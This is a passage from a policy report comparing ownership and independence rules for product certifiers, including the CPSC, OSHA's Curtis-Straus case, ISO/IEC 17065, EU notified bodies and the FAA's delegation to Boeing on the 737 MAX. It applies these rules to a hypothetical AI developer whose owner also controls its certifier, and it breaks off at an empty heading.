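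The regulation has a separate limit for people who invest in two rating agencies. In the text that ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, publishes, an investor with 5% of one agency may not hold 5% of another or have the power to appoint its directors, unless the two belong to the same group. The legislators took the figure from a directive that makes investors disclose a holding of 5% of the votes in a listed company. They added that EU rating agencies were unlisted and that unlisted companies usually have few shareholders, so even a minority stake could be influential. A similar limit for AI would help rival developers that want to avoid an operator's certifier, since the operator could not also buy into another certifier they might use.

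### The CPSC's test for laboratories

Makers of many children's products sold in the United States must send samples to a laboratory that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted. By statute, a laboratory needs special approval if the manufacturer owns, manages or controls it. The current regulation, the CPSC's *What are the types of third party conformity assessment bodies?*, treats any one of three facts as sufficient:

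- The manufacturer holds at least 10% of the laboratory, directly or indirectly.
- The laboratory and the manufacturer have "a common 'parent' entity" as owner.
- The manufacturer can appoint any member of the laboratory's governing body or its presiding official, or can hire, dismiss or set the pay of its staff, "regardless of whether this ability is ever exercised".

The CPSC calculates an indirect stake by multiplying the percentages along the ownership chain. The result measures a claim on profits better than it measures power. Suppose a developer owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, which owns 51% of the certifier. The developer can outvote everyone else at every link, but its indirect stake is 0.51⁴, or about 6.8%. The appointment test would probably catch this arrangement, which the percentage misses.

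The common parent test has no percentage threshold. The CPSC reasons in its *Record of Commission Action* (2013) that the parent holds the manufacturer's interests even if the manufacturer owns none of the laboratory.

A laboratory that a manufacturer controls under any of these criteria must apply for "firewalled" status before it can test that manufacturer's products for certification, but it counts as independent when it tests anyone else's. Under the same rule, a certifier controlled by an AI developer would count as independent when it assessed the developer's rivals, even though they have the most to fear from it.

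The commissioners disagreed about the appointment test. Staff had proposed that a manufacturer should count as controlling a laboratory only if it appointed a majority of the board, but two of the three commissioners lowered the threshold to a single seat. Commissioner Nancy Nord objected that nobody had shown manufacturers using appointees to manipulate laboratories, and compared the change to "squashing an ant with a sledge hammer". Commissioner Robert Adler replied that a laboratory cannot be truly independent if a manufacturer can force it to accept a director, however many seats are involved.

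Nord has the better textual argument. Adler relied on the words "in whole or in part", which the statute uses for government laboratories but not for manufacturers' laboratories. Adler also pointed out, however, that crossing the threshold only moves a laboratory into a different category and does not close it, which makes a low threshold easier to defend. Nord also objected that the rule would cover a laboratory that does no work for the manufacturer concerned. That objection seems mistaken, because the adopted text applies only if the laboratory intends to test that manufacturer's products.

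The CPSC is much stricter about governments. It treats a laboratory as governmental if a government owns at least 1% of it, gives it any direct funding other than fees for work, or can affect its test results, budget, choice of work or continued existence. Part of the difference comes from the statute, which covers laboratories that a government owns or controls even in part.

### Hard cases

The table shows whether each of seven arrangements counts as control, or is otherwise disqualifying, under the wording of each test. A regulator with all the facts might decide some cases differently. "General standard" means that no specific SEC prohibition clearly applies and the result depends on what a reasonable investor would conclude.

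| Arrangement | ISO/IEC 17065 | SEC | European Union | CPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's founder and chair holds 8% of the certifier | No, but a risk to manage | Yes, over 5% | Disclosure, or a ban if the founder has significant influence | No |
| The certifier's founder and chair holds 8% of the developer | No, but a risk to manage | Yes, if the chair supervises assessments or is a shareholder | Disclosure, if the chair is also a shareholder | No |
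| The developer's owner appoints the board of a non-profit certifier that has no shares | No, but a risk to manage | Probably, as a parent or associated entity | A ban if the owner is a member of the certifier, otherwise unclear | Unclear |
| One donor funds the certifier and owns developer stock | No, but a risk to manage | General standard | No, unless the donor is a shareholder or member | No |
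| The lead assessor's spouse owns 1% of the developer | No, but the assessor must reveal it | Yes | Outside the shareholding limits | No |
| One parent wholly owns both companies | No, but some staff must stay apart | Yes | A ban | Yes |
| A contract lets the developer veto publication | No, but a risk to manage | General standard | No | No |

The result for the founder depends on which body the founder chairs and which test applies. The CPSC counts the manufacturer's stake in a laboratory, so the founder's personal 8% is irrelevant, as 30% would be, unless it comes with one of the other powers. The SEC sets limits in both directions and on both companies' people, and it is the only one of the four with a limit that plainly covers the spouse.

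The CPSC's wording has a gap when the certifier is a non-profit without shares. If the developer appoints the certifier's directors, the appointment test applies. If the developer's owner appoints them, neither test applies, because the developer has no power of appointment and the common parent test requires the parent to own both bodies, but nobody owns a non-profit without shares. The CPSC could still try to rely on the statute's broader words, "owned, managed, or controlled".

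A donor can have as much power as an owner, because the certifier may close if the money stops. The CPSC's test for governments covers direct funding of any amount, but its test for manufacturers does not mention funding. The SEC's rule forbids loans from shareholders with significant influence over the client, apart from a few ordinary bank loans. It has no specific prohibition on gifts, even though a donor would have more influence than someone who lent the same money on fixed terms.

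The veto over publication is partly normal practice. ISO requires certifiers to keep most of what they learn about a client confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure, and lets each scheme decide how much information about issued certificates to make public. A developer could therefore keep a failed assessment secret without a special contract. The EU regulation offers a partial remedy by requiring rating agencies to disclose which companies or debts they have received for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the client never orders a final one. A similar duty on AI certifiers would reveal that a developer had applied and then withdrawn, though not why.

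### Percentages and actual influence

A percentage threshold is easy to apply. A certifier can usually check it against its list of shareholders, and the regulator does not have to judge anyone's motives. The CPSC reported that applicants had easily understood its 10% threshold during three years of use. The commission had also considered treating a laboratory as controlled if a contract with a manufacturer limited the laboratory's services or other customers. In *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013), it dropped the idea because such contracts vary so much that assessing each one would be impractical and would do little for safety.

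The figures are weakly supported. The CPSC estimated that a manufacturer with a stake of less than 10% and no other form of control posed a low risk, and noted that the Federal Communications Commission used 10% for ownership disclosures. The EU's legislators also took their 5% figure from disclosure law. Neither body offered measurements of how influence grows with the size of a stake. An operator who knows the limit can also stay just below it, for example by holding 9.9%.

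The operator's percentage stake in the certifier is also a poor guide to its incentive. In the illustrative model above, with P = 10, R = 20 and L = 50, an operator that owned both companies outright would pass a bad product if the chance of exposure was below 14.3%. If the operator owned all of the developer and only 8% of the certifier, but could still direct the certifier, it would bear only 8% of the certifier's loss, and the limit would rise to 10/(0.08 × 20 + 50), or 19.4%. For a given amount of influence, a smaller stake makes the operator more lenient, but a percentage test is less likely to count it as control.

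A test based on ownership percentage can also be too broad. The CPSC concedes that many of the laboratories it must list as governmental have a small government stake and little or no government involvement, so the label may be of no use to the public.

A test of actual influence could avoid both kinds of error, but "actual influence" has two meanings. It can mean that someone has distorted a result. A commenter asked the CPSC to classify government laboratories by that standard, and Nord took a similar view of manufacturers' appointees, preferring to wait until a manufacturer was using an appointee improperly. The CPSC refused the request, reading "subject to undue influence" as meaning vulnerable to such influence. Its reading seems right for AI certifiers, since customers might rely on a distorted certificate for years before anyone could prove the distortion.

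Actual influence can also mean the power to influence, whether or not anyone uses it. The EU's "significant influence" clause, the Malaysian definition and the SEC's general standard all work roughly this way, and such tests can cover donors and contracts. They are difficult to apply because someone must examine each relationship. ISO leaves much of that work to the certifier, so under common control the operator's own employees would do it.

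The CPSC's test for government laboratories is probably the best starting point for AI, because it lists specific powers and is fairly easy to check. With the operator in the government's place, it would cover the donor, the non-profit's board and the founder with 8% of the certifier. It would miss the spouse and perhaps the veto over publication, so it would need a family rule like the SEC's and a clause on contracts. It would also include some certifiers that are independent in practice, such as one with a small grant from a developer and a dozen other funders. Including them is tolerable if meeting the test leads to disclosure or closer supervision, but much harder to justify if it leads to a ban.

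## Rules that require a certifier to be independent of the maker

Rules differ on whether a certifier may assess a product made by a company under the same control. ISO's standard for product certifiers allows this on certain conditions, while US law on outside reviewers of medical devices prohibits it. Other authorities take positions between these two, and the US workplace safety agency has moved from a strict position towards ISO's.

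### Bans and duties in ISO/IEC 17065

According to ISO, certification is valuable because it creates trust when an impartial and competent third party shows that a product meets its requirements. The IECEx checklist reproduces the twelve clauses on impartiality in section 4.2 of ISO/IEC 17065. The opening clauses make the certifier responsible for its impartiality and forbid it to let "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise that impartiality. They also require the certifier to identify and reduce risks to impartiality, and its top management to commit to impartiality. In the running example, the certifier's top management answers to the operator, so its commitment is about as reliable as the operator's own.

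Under clause 4.2.6, the certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the product it certifies. It also may not offer its clients consultancy, which includes taking part in a product's design. The certifier can therefore explain to a rival developer why its model failed but cannot help redesign the filters. A note permits the certifier to use certified products it needs for its own work. That would apparently let it grade answers with its sister company's model, despite the shared blind spots described earlier.

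The definition of control leaves sister companies outside this ban. Clause 4.2.8 supports that reading because it covers the case where a separate but related company "offers or produces the certified product", which would be unnecessary if the standard already prohibited certification in that case. ISO/IEC 17065 therefore sets rules for common control between sister companies but does not ban it.

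An accreditor could still justify a refusal by citing ISO's definition of a certifier as a third-party body, since a certifier whose owner also owns the applicant may not be one. But a specific clause normally prevails over a general definition. Under ISO's definition of impartiality, a certifier can also have conflicts of interest if it has resolved them "so as not to adversely influence" its activities, and the operator would claim to have done this.

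### What the staff-separation rule leaves out

Clause 4.2.8 separates the developer's staff from the certifier's managers, reviewers and decision-makers, but does not cover the people who run the tests. ISO's separate standards on testing and inspection cover their impartiality. Clause 6.2.2.2 lets a certifier outsource tests to a body that is not independent, such as a client's laboratory, if the certifier manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. The developer's security team could therefore send the 2,000 trick requests to its model, and the certifier could review the logs.

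The operator may also fall outside the clause. If it acts through a holding company that makes nothing, the holding company's executives are not the developer's staff, and they are not the certifier's managers unless they hold a management post there. They could still appoint the certifier's director and set its budget, subject only to the general duty in clause 4.2.7 to prevent related companies from compromising the certifier's impartiality.

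Other clauses limit what the operator can do with that power. Nobody who took part in the evaluation may review it or decide on the certificate. The person who decides must work for the certifier or an entity it controls, so the operator cannot pass a borderline case to an executive at the parent company, but the standard exempts committee members. People who helped design a product may not review or decide on it for a period that the certifier or the scheme sets, often two years.

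*Statement of Impartiality by Top Management*, from the German certifier TÜV Saarland Certification, repeats the staff rule and adds that people involved in certification take no professional instructions from top management, other business units or affiliated companies. If the operator's certifier kept such a promise, its director could not tell a reviewer how to decide, but could still choose a different reviewer next time.

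These clauses protect rivals less than they protect the public. The certifier must serve all applicants within its scope, apply its procedures without discrimination and impose no undue financial conditions, so the operator could not turn a rival away or charge it a punitive fee. But the staff-separation rule, clause 4.2.8, applies only where the related company makes the certified product. If the certifier declined its sister company's model and assessed only the two rivals, the clause would, on a literal reading, no longer apply. The rivals would then have to rely on the certifier's general duties of impartiality and confidentiality to protect their files from the sister company's staff, who would have a strong interest in seeing them.

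### The impartiality mechanism

Section 5.2 requires every certifier to have a "mechanism for safeguarding its impartiality", such as a committee. The committee comments on the certifier's policies, any tendency to let commercial considerations interfere, and anything else that affects confidence in the certifier's work. A2LA, a US accreditor, gives the example of a certifier that charges extra for a quick decision. The committee can examine the fee and conclude that it endangers impartiality. In the running example, the committee might ask why the certifier spent less time testing the developer's model than testing rivals' models.

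No single interest may predominate on the committee, and ISO counts all the certifier's own personnel as one interest. It does not specify how to count a sister company. Suppose the committee has one member each from the certifier, the developer, a rival and an insurer. If each has one vote, the operator's companies hold half the votes. A2LA suggests weighting votes to restore balance, for example by giving two members of a certifier's staff half a vote each. If the members from the certifier and the developer each had half a vote, the operator's share would fall to a third.

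The committee's main power is to inform the accreditor, the authorities or other interested parties if top management ignores its advice, as long as it respects clients' confidentiality. This is a safeguard because the operator cannot lawfully silence the committee by instructing the certifier's staff. But the certifier identifies the interested parties and invites them to join, and the committee need not have any say over individual certificates. ISO also permits a government authority or the owner of the certification scheme to run the committee. Under common control that seems clearly better, because the operator would then have no part in choosing the members.

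ISO entitles the committee to all the information it needs, but evidence of interference may be in the operator's files rather than the certifier's. Standards Malaysia partly addresses this by allowing accreditors to follow limited audit trails through the records of both the certifier and a related body, and to go further into the related body's records if they find failures of impartiality. An accreditor with this access could look for an email in which the operator commented on the three usable answers.

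### A stricter guide and a pending revision

OIML G 21, a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, covers the certification of prepackaged goods, which usually means checking that a package holds the stated quantity. It is stricter about corporate groups, and recommends that a certifier refuse work if a relationship poses an unacceptable threat to impartiality. One of its examples is a certifier that belongs to the corporation, holding company or manufacturer asking it for certification. The guide is plainly meant to cover the whole group, though the operator might object that the applicant in the running example is the developer rather than the holding company.

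Section 4.2 of ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certifier to eliminate or minimise a risk, but doesn't specify what to do if the remaining risk is still too great. OIML G 21 also applies its two-year exclusion to anyone who has worked for the applicant, and to people who handle complaints and appeals as well as those who make certification decisions. However, its provisions use "should" throughout, so they are recommendations.

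The stricter wording covers the less dangerous products. It applies to goods such as flour, where a short-weight bag mostly costs the buyer a little money, while certifiers of equipment for explosive atmospheres work to ISO/IEC 17065. An AI scheme would therefore have no good reason to treat the ISO clauses as the strictest rules a certifier could reasonably accept.

ISO's rules may soon change. ISO confirmed the 2012 edition in 2024 and lists it as current but due for revision. ISO's *Konformitätsbewertung* (2025), a draft amendment, went to a vote in late 2025 but was later cancelled by ISO. It mostly concerned terminology and the language of risk. A full new edition is now at the final draft stage. Its German version, DIN's *Konformitätsbewertung* (2026), was open for public comment until 28 October 2026. The draft keeps both sections on impartiality under their old headings, and its scope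 still describes certification as a third-party activity. The clauses under those headings may have changed, so a scheme that relies on the rule for sister companies should check it against the new edition.

### OSHA and the Curtis-Straus case

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires the laboratories it recognises to be "completely independent" of the employers who have to use certified equipment and of the manufacturers and vendors of the products they test (29 CFR 1910.7). OSHA (1995) explained that a laboratory need not carry out every function separately from the manufacturer, because the requirement concerns analysis and decision-making.

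On ownership, OSHA was much stricter. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) sets out the policy of the time. OSHA presumed that a laboratory was under improper pressure in any of these cases:

- The laboratory was organisationally affiliated with a manufacturer, vendor or major user of products that needed certification.
- Such a company, or its major owners, held more than 2% of the laboratory.
- Such a company, or its major owners, gave the laboratory significant financing.
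- Someone in a substantial position at the laboratory had a significant financial interest in such a company, or was one of its directors or key staff.

The laboratory could rebut the presumption with "clear and convincing evidence". OSHA put the burden on the laboratory because the laboratory had the relevant information, and OSHA could not analyse every laboratory's ownership and finances in depth. The term "major owners" covers the operator directly. An operator who owned the developer and only 3% of the certifier would trigger the presumption, as would a major owner of the developer who gave the certifier a large grant.

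The testing group Bureau Veritas bought Curtis-Straus, a Massachusetts laboratory, in 2005. The investment company Wendel controlled Bureau Veritas and held shares in Legrand, a French maker of electrical products. Some executives and directors served at more than one of these companies. When OSHA questioned the laboratory's independence in 2007, it pointed to its long record of integrity, its remote connection with Legrand, its compliance committee and its firewalls. It saw no reason to believe that board members would start "a complex international conspiracy" to compromise it.

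OSHA was not persuaded and made a negative finding in January 2010, partly because it had neither the resources nor the expertise to follow all of Wendel's and Legrand's acquisitions, products and operations. Wendel then reduced its stake in Legrand from 32% to 11.1%, and later to about 6%, while keeping about 51% of Bureau Veritas. OSHA proposed to deny renewal in October 2011 but granted it in April 2014, accepting the laboratory's proposed conditions and adding others. The laboratory had offered to track Wendel's acquisitions, have additional people witness and review tests on Wendel companies' products, undergo internal and external audits, and temporarily limit itself to existing clients and products.

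The result is hard to reconcile with the wording of the regulation. OSHA found that Curtis-Straus was not free from commercial and financial pressures and had failed to rebut the presumption, yet it also found the laboratory "completely independent". The finding of independence therefore depended entirely on the conditions. OSHA sensibly limited this approach by declining to impose conditions that it could not audit effectively. It also did not always seem inclined to compromise. OSHA (2007) proposed to deny renewal to another laboratory, ETI, after a preliminary finding that it was not independent.

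OSHA was also concerned about the conflict over rivals, and asked how Curtis-Straus would guarantee that it would not test products made by Legrand or its competitors. The CPSC's rule, by contrast, treats a manufacturer's laboratory as independent when it tests a competitor's goods. If OSHA had applied its approach to the running example, it might have barred the certifier from assessing the developer's model and both rivals' models, leaving the certifier with no work in a market of three developers.

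A laboratory that applies for renewal on time keeps its recognition until OSHA makes a final decision, so Curtis-Straus remained recognised for almost nine years after the takeover. An operator that bought an established AI certifier could have several generations of models certified during a delay that long, even if the regulator eventually decided against it.

OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019) cancelled the directive that contained the 2% presumption, along with the 1995 explanation. A laboratory now satisfies the regulation by meeting the applicable criteria in ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO's standard for testing laboratories, and OSHA's supplementary policies. The emphasis is on how well the laboratory identifies, eliminates and controls risks to its impartiality. The operator's certifier would therefore start from the ISO clauses.

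The new edition of the inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020 also puts more weight on how inspectors actually manage risks to impartiality than on "how the org chart looks", according to Singapore Accreditation Council's *Publication of ISO IEC 17020:2026*. This makes some sense, since much influence can be missing from an org chart. But outsiders can check an ownership chart, whereas they mostly have to trust a certifier's account of its own risk management.

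### Outside reviewers of medical devices

US law is stricter about the private organisations that review some medical devices before sale. Section 523 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accredit them to carry out the initial review. The reviewer recommends a decision, and the FDA makes the final one.

No manufacturer, supplier or vendor of devices may own or control an accredited reviewer, and the reviewer may have no "organizational, material, or financial affiliation" with one. The reviewer may not design, make, promote or sell devices. It must keep officers and employees away from any device in which they have a financial conflict of interest, and publish an annual report on its compliance with that duty. The ban on affiliation covers all device manufacturers, so a reviewer whose sister company makes devices would violate it even if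 the reviewer declined that company's applications.

The operator's certifier would fail this test. A holding company that makes nothing might not count as a manufacturer, but a certifier with the same owner as a developer is organisationally affiliated with it, and probably financially too. The certifier therefore could not assess its sister company's model or rivals' models. The statute has no exception for affiliated certifiers that set up a firewall.

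The Act removes the conflict of interest that comes from ownership, but payment still creates one because the manufacturer chooses the reviewer and pays it a negotiated fee. A lenient reviewer can do only limited damage because it recommends clearance and the FDA makes the final decision. If an AI certifier's certificates took effect without a government decision, that check would be missing, which is a reason to make the certifier's independence rules at least as strict.

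### EU notified bodies and trade associations

The EU's Decision 768/2008/EC provides model clauses that legislators adapt for laws on particular products. Under these clauses, a notified body, which is a certifier that a member state designates under such a law, must be "a third-party body independent of the organisation or the product it assesses". The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be the designer, manufacturer, supplier, owner or user of the products they assess, or take part directly in designing or marketing them.

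The article also requires notified bodies to be free from all pressures and inducements, particularly financial ones, that might influence their judgment. The pay of top managers and assessors must not depend on the number of assessments or their results. A bonus for each certificate would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether a bonus tied to the whole group's profits would break it, though such a bonus has much the same effect if those profits depend heavily on one model.

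The article does not expressly bar a company from certifying its sister company. It makes notified bodies responsible for the effects of their subsidiaries and subcontractors, but does not mention parent companies. The operator's certifier would therefore have to meet the general requirement of independence from the developer, which seems very difficult if the same person can dismiss the directors of both. ISO's looser clauses could help the certifier, because a body that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The national authority could still find that separating the staff is not enough to make the certifier independent of the developer. EU law also has special rules for certain in-house bodies, and the AI Act has its own article on notified bodies.

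Under the Decision, a body that belongs to a trade association may count as a third party even if the association's members design, make or use the products, as long as the body demonstrates that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. AI developers could therefore set up an association with its own certifier if the certifier met these conditions.

An association has different incentives from a single operator. Suppose ten members share the certifier's losses equally in the illustrative model above, where a false pass earns the developer 10 and exposure costs the certifier 20. If the certifier passes one member's bad model and is found out, the other nine lose a total of 18 and gain nothing, so they have good reason to object. But all ten gain from an easy standard and may also favor one that keeps out a newcomer. The allowance is therefore safest where somebody outside the association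 writes the criteria.

### The cost of independence

Most of these rules do not require an outside certifier to repeat work the manufacturer has already done, though such repetition is the usual complaint about outside certification. Both ISO and OSHA allow certifiers to use test data from organisations that are not independent, and require independence mainly for judging the data and deciding whether to certify.

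Rereading a developer's test logs is probably cheaper for an independent certifier than running the tests again, but a certifier that rereads only a small sample will often miss answers that were wrongly recorded as harmless. Suppose the developer runs 2,000 attempts, gets four usable answers and records all four as harmless. If the certifier rereads 200 of the logged answers at random, it has about a 34% chance of finding at least one of the four. If it rereads 1,000, the chance is about 94%. Even rereading every logged answer would not reveal attempts that the developer left out of the logs.

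A second objection is that a strict rule could reduce the supply of certifiers. Large investors own many kinds of company, so a competent laboratory could be disqualified because of a small stake elsewhere in the group. Curtis-Straus had a fair complaint of this kind by 2012, when Wendel held only about 6% of Legrand. The objection is stronger for AI, where few people have the necessary skills and an investor willing to pay for a certifier may well own shares in a developer. An authority could respond by letting the laboratory work only for clients that are neither connected to the investor's companies nor competing with them. But where there are only a few developers, nearly every client would be a competitor, and the only effective remedy may be for the investor to sell its stake in either the certifier or the developer.

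Common control may not save money. Suppose a certifier has fixed costs of 12 a year and three clients, the operator's own developer and two rivals, who each pay 4. If the rivals refuse to show their models' weaknesses to a competitor's company, the operator must pay all 12 and the rivals must pay for a second certifier. If that certifier has the same fixed costs, the industry's total doubles to 24.

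Managing a conflict also creates more work for the regulator than banning it. Under a ban, OSHA would have needed to show only that Wendel owned a large part of both companies, which was public knowledge. To supervise conditions instead, it needed to follow every acquisition by an international investment group, and it admitted that it lacked the means to do so. AI regulators would face the same problem, made harder because the product can change from month to month.

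## In-house certifiers allowed behind a firewall

Some regulators let a maker control the body that assesses its products, but require a firewall: rules that keep the maker's managers away from the body's staff, data, pay and decisions. US consumer law and EU product law allow this for fairly narrow tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has gone much further, delegating most of the certification work on some Boeing aircraft to Boeing's own employees. That arrangement provides the fullest evidence on whether a firewall works.

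### Firewalled laboratories in US consumer law

A laboratory that a manufacturer controls may test that manufacturer's children's products once the CPSC has accepted it as "firewalled". The conditions come from a statute, 15 U.S.C. 2063(f), which the CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* summarises. The CPSC must find, by a formal order, that accepting the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as the manufacturer's use of an independent one. It must also find that the laboratory has procedures to ensure that:

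- the manufacturer and other interested parties cannot exert undue influence on test results;
- the CPSC hears immediately of any attempt to hide results or influence them;
- people can report alleged influence to the CPSC in confidence.

Under the regulation, 16 CFR 1112, applicants must submit their written policies, staff training records and charts showing whom the laboratory's employees report to in the wider company. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the regulation also counts a trade association as a manufacturer. A toy makers' association would therefore need a firewall for its laboratory, whereas under the EU's model clauses an association's certifier may count as a third party.

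Manufacturers have duties even if they use an independent laboratory. The statute (Justia, *2012 US Code*, 2012) requires the CPSC to guard against undue influence on any laboratory. Under the resulting rule (CustomsMobile, *Undue influence*), company officials must declare in writing that such influence is unacceptable. Every appropriate employee must take training on the subject and sign a statement confirming that they took it.

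The comparison with an independent laboratory is a sensible test, because an in-house laboratory may be better at finding faults and worse at reporting them. In a hypothetical case, an independent laboratory finds 80% of faulty products and reports them all, while the maker's laboratory finds 90% but withholds a share s of those findings. The maker's laboratory protects consumers equally well if 0.9 × (1 − s) is at least 0.8, so s can be no more than 11%. If it finds only 80%, s must be zero. The CPSC cannot easily measure s, so it has to predict s from an application that describes how the laboratory ought to behave.

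In Compliance's *CPSC recognizes 'firewalled' Conformity Assessment Bodies* reports that the commission voted to grant this status to four more laboratories, which also needed accreditation to ISO's standard for testing laboratories. Another US agency has copied the conditions almost word for word, according to Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 1110.502*. It applies them to bodies that audit the data security of companies with access to a restricted federal file of death records.

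However, a firewalled laboratory has a much smaller job than the certifier in the running example. Federal rules set the requirements, such as the limit on lead, and the laboratory only tests against them. The manufacturer then issues the certificate based on those tests, as the CPSC explained in 2013. An operator's AI certifier might set the requirements, run the tests and issue the certificate, which would give the operator more opportunities for influence than a toy maker has.

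### The EU's accredited in-house bodies

EU law draws a similar line between routine testing and larger judgments. Article R21 of Decision 768/2008/EC, in *Reference Provisions for Community Harmonisation Legislation for Products* (2020), lets a company use an "accredited in-house body". The body must be a separate part of the company, with no role in designing, producing, supplying, installing, using or maintaining the products it assesses. The national accreditor must accredit it, and its reporting lines must ensure its impartiality. It may work only for that company.

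The last condition removes the conflict of interest over rivals because the body never sees a competitor's product. That condition would disqualify the certifier in the running example, which sells assessments to two rival developers.

The Decision divides assessment procedures into modules, and in-house bodies may take part in only four:

| Module | What the in-house body does | Who examines the design |
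|---|---|---|
| A1 | Tests specific aspects of each product | The manufacturer |
| A2 | Checks products at random intervals | The manufacturer |
| C1 | Tests specific aspects of each product | A notified body, beforehand |
| C2 | Checks products at random intervals | A notified body, beforehand |

In all four, the manufacturer declares that the product conforms. If a law requires an outside body to examine the design or approve a quality system, the manufacturer cannot use its own body for that step. Legislators can narrow the choice further. For example, the law on measuring instruments allows in-house bodies only for modules A2 and C2, according to *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*.

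In-house certifiers are allowed because of their competence. A European Commission paper says manufacturers often run very well equipped laboratories, which are sometimes more capable than certain outside bodies.

An AI scheme could divide the work in the same way. An outside certifier would examine each new model, and an in-house body would repeat a fixed set of trick requests after each minor update. Someone outside the developer would have to decide which updates are minor, because a small change in training can greatly change how a model behaves.

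### Inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020

ISO's standard for inspection bodies also accepts some that are not independent. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorted them into three types. A Type A body had to be independent of the parties involved, so it could not share an owner with them if that owner could influence an inspection's outcome. A Type B body was an identifiable part of an organisation and inspected only for that organisation. A Type C body could belong to a manufacturer and inspect for anyone, as long as safeguards separated inspection from other work.

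A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out on 27 March 2026. Inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* from UKAS, the UK's national accreditor, so certificates under both editions will be in use until 2029. The new edition replaces the three types of inspection body with two, Type A and "Type non-A", according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*. CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) notes that all bodies must be impartial, whether or not they are independent.

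European Accreditation thinks the two categories reduce ambiguity. They also seem to remove useful information, because a body that inspects only its owner's products now has the same label as one that also inspects competitors' products. Under the old edition, the operator's certifier would have been Type C at best, and a rival developer could have taken that label as a warning. Under the new edition, the rival has to ask whom else the certifier works for.

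### How the FAA delegates certification to Boeing

The FAA approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate, and each newly built aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. US law lets the agency delegate much of the work behind both certificates. The most detailed account of this delegation is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

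The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, many of them manufacturers' employees, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which delegates to companies instead. Boeing appoints, pays and supervises about 1,500 delegates, whose duty is to represent the FAA. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, a check the engineer believed had disappeared.

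Boeing's managers and advisers also stood between the delegates and the FAA's specialists. The FAA wanted this buffer because delegates had been sending its specialists too many questions. An international team of aviation authorities that reviewed the MAX's certification found that the buffer prevented delegates from freely raising concerns.

The team counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, about one for every 62 delegates. If each engineer had spent a full working year of 1,800 hours on supervision, each delegate would have received about 29 hours, but the engineers also had their own certification work.

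The FAA intended the programme for well-understood, low-risk designs and planned to certify new or safety-critical features itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What the delegates knew about the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had initially reviewed the MCAS safety documents itself but later delegated that review. When Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, it did not update the relevant certification plans or notify the FAA's oversight office, whose staff learned of the change only after the first crash.

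The House committee found four cases in which Boeing delegates knew something the FAA should arguably have known:

- In 2013, a delegate approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016, a delegate questioned whether MCAS could activate repeatedly, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft. Boeing saw no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments.
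- Between 2015 and 2018, several delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator. The pilot had judged the result "catastrophic".
- In 2017, a delegate knew that a sensor warning on most of the MAX fleet did not work, although the certified design required it.

Boeing disputes the first case, saying its team merely agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replies that the same record limited the name to internal use.

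None of the four cases involves a forged test result. In the second, the delegate raised the problem, as a good assessor should, but only colleagues at Boeing heard it. In the third, the delegates had no specific duty to tell the FAA. A rule like the CPSC's, which requires immediate notice of attempts to influence results, would probably have made no difference in either case, because the information could stay inside Boeing without anyone applying pressure.

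In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its delegates, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 respondents, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for both the FAA and Boeing.

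Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, answered that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure. This is consistent with the other figures, since people may know the procedure but be afraid to use it. The respondents chose to take part and may not have been typical, but 39% of the 520, or about 200 people, reported pressure. Even if no other delegates had felt any, that would be about one in seven of all delegates. The survey does not show how many of those who felt pressure changed a decision because of it.

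Boeing had already promised to keep the roles apart. In a December 2015 settlement with the FAA, it agreed that the two leaders of its ODA unit "will not advocate" for the company. The survey took place less than a year later.

The FAA, which oversaw the in-house certifiers, was also weak. Its senior managers sometimes rejected their own experts' safety advice and sided with Boeing, as they did on the MAX's rudder cables. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the safety staff responded. One employee described the FAA as badly outmatched in meetings with Boeing.

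Delegation's contribution to the crashes is harder to establish. Nobody can observe how the FAA's own engineers would have handled MCAS, and the committee accepts that the ODA programme does not explain every problem with the aircraft. The international reviewers thought that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have noticed that it could overpower other flight controls. That seems plausible, but they made this judgment after the crashes.

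### The 2020 reforms and the 2024 panel

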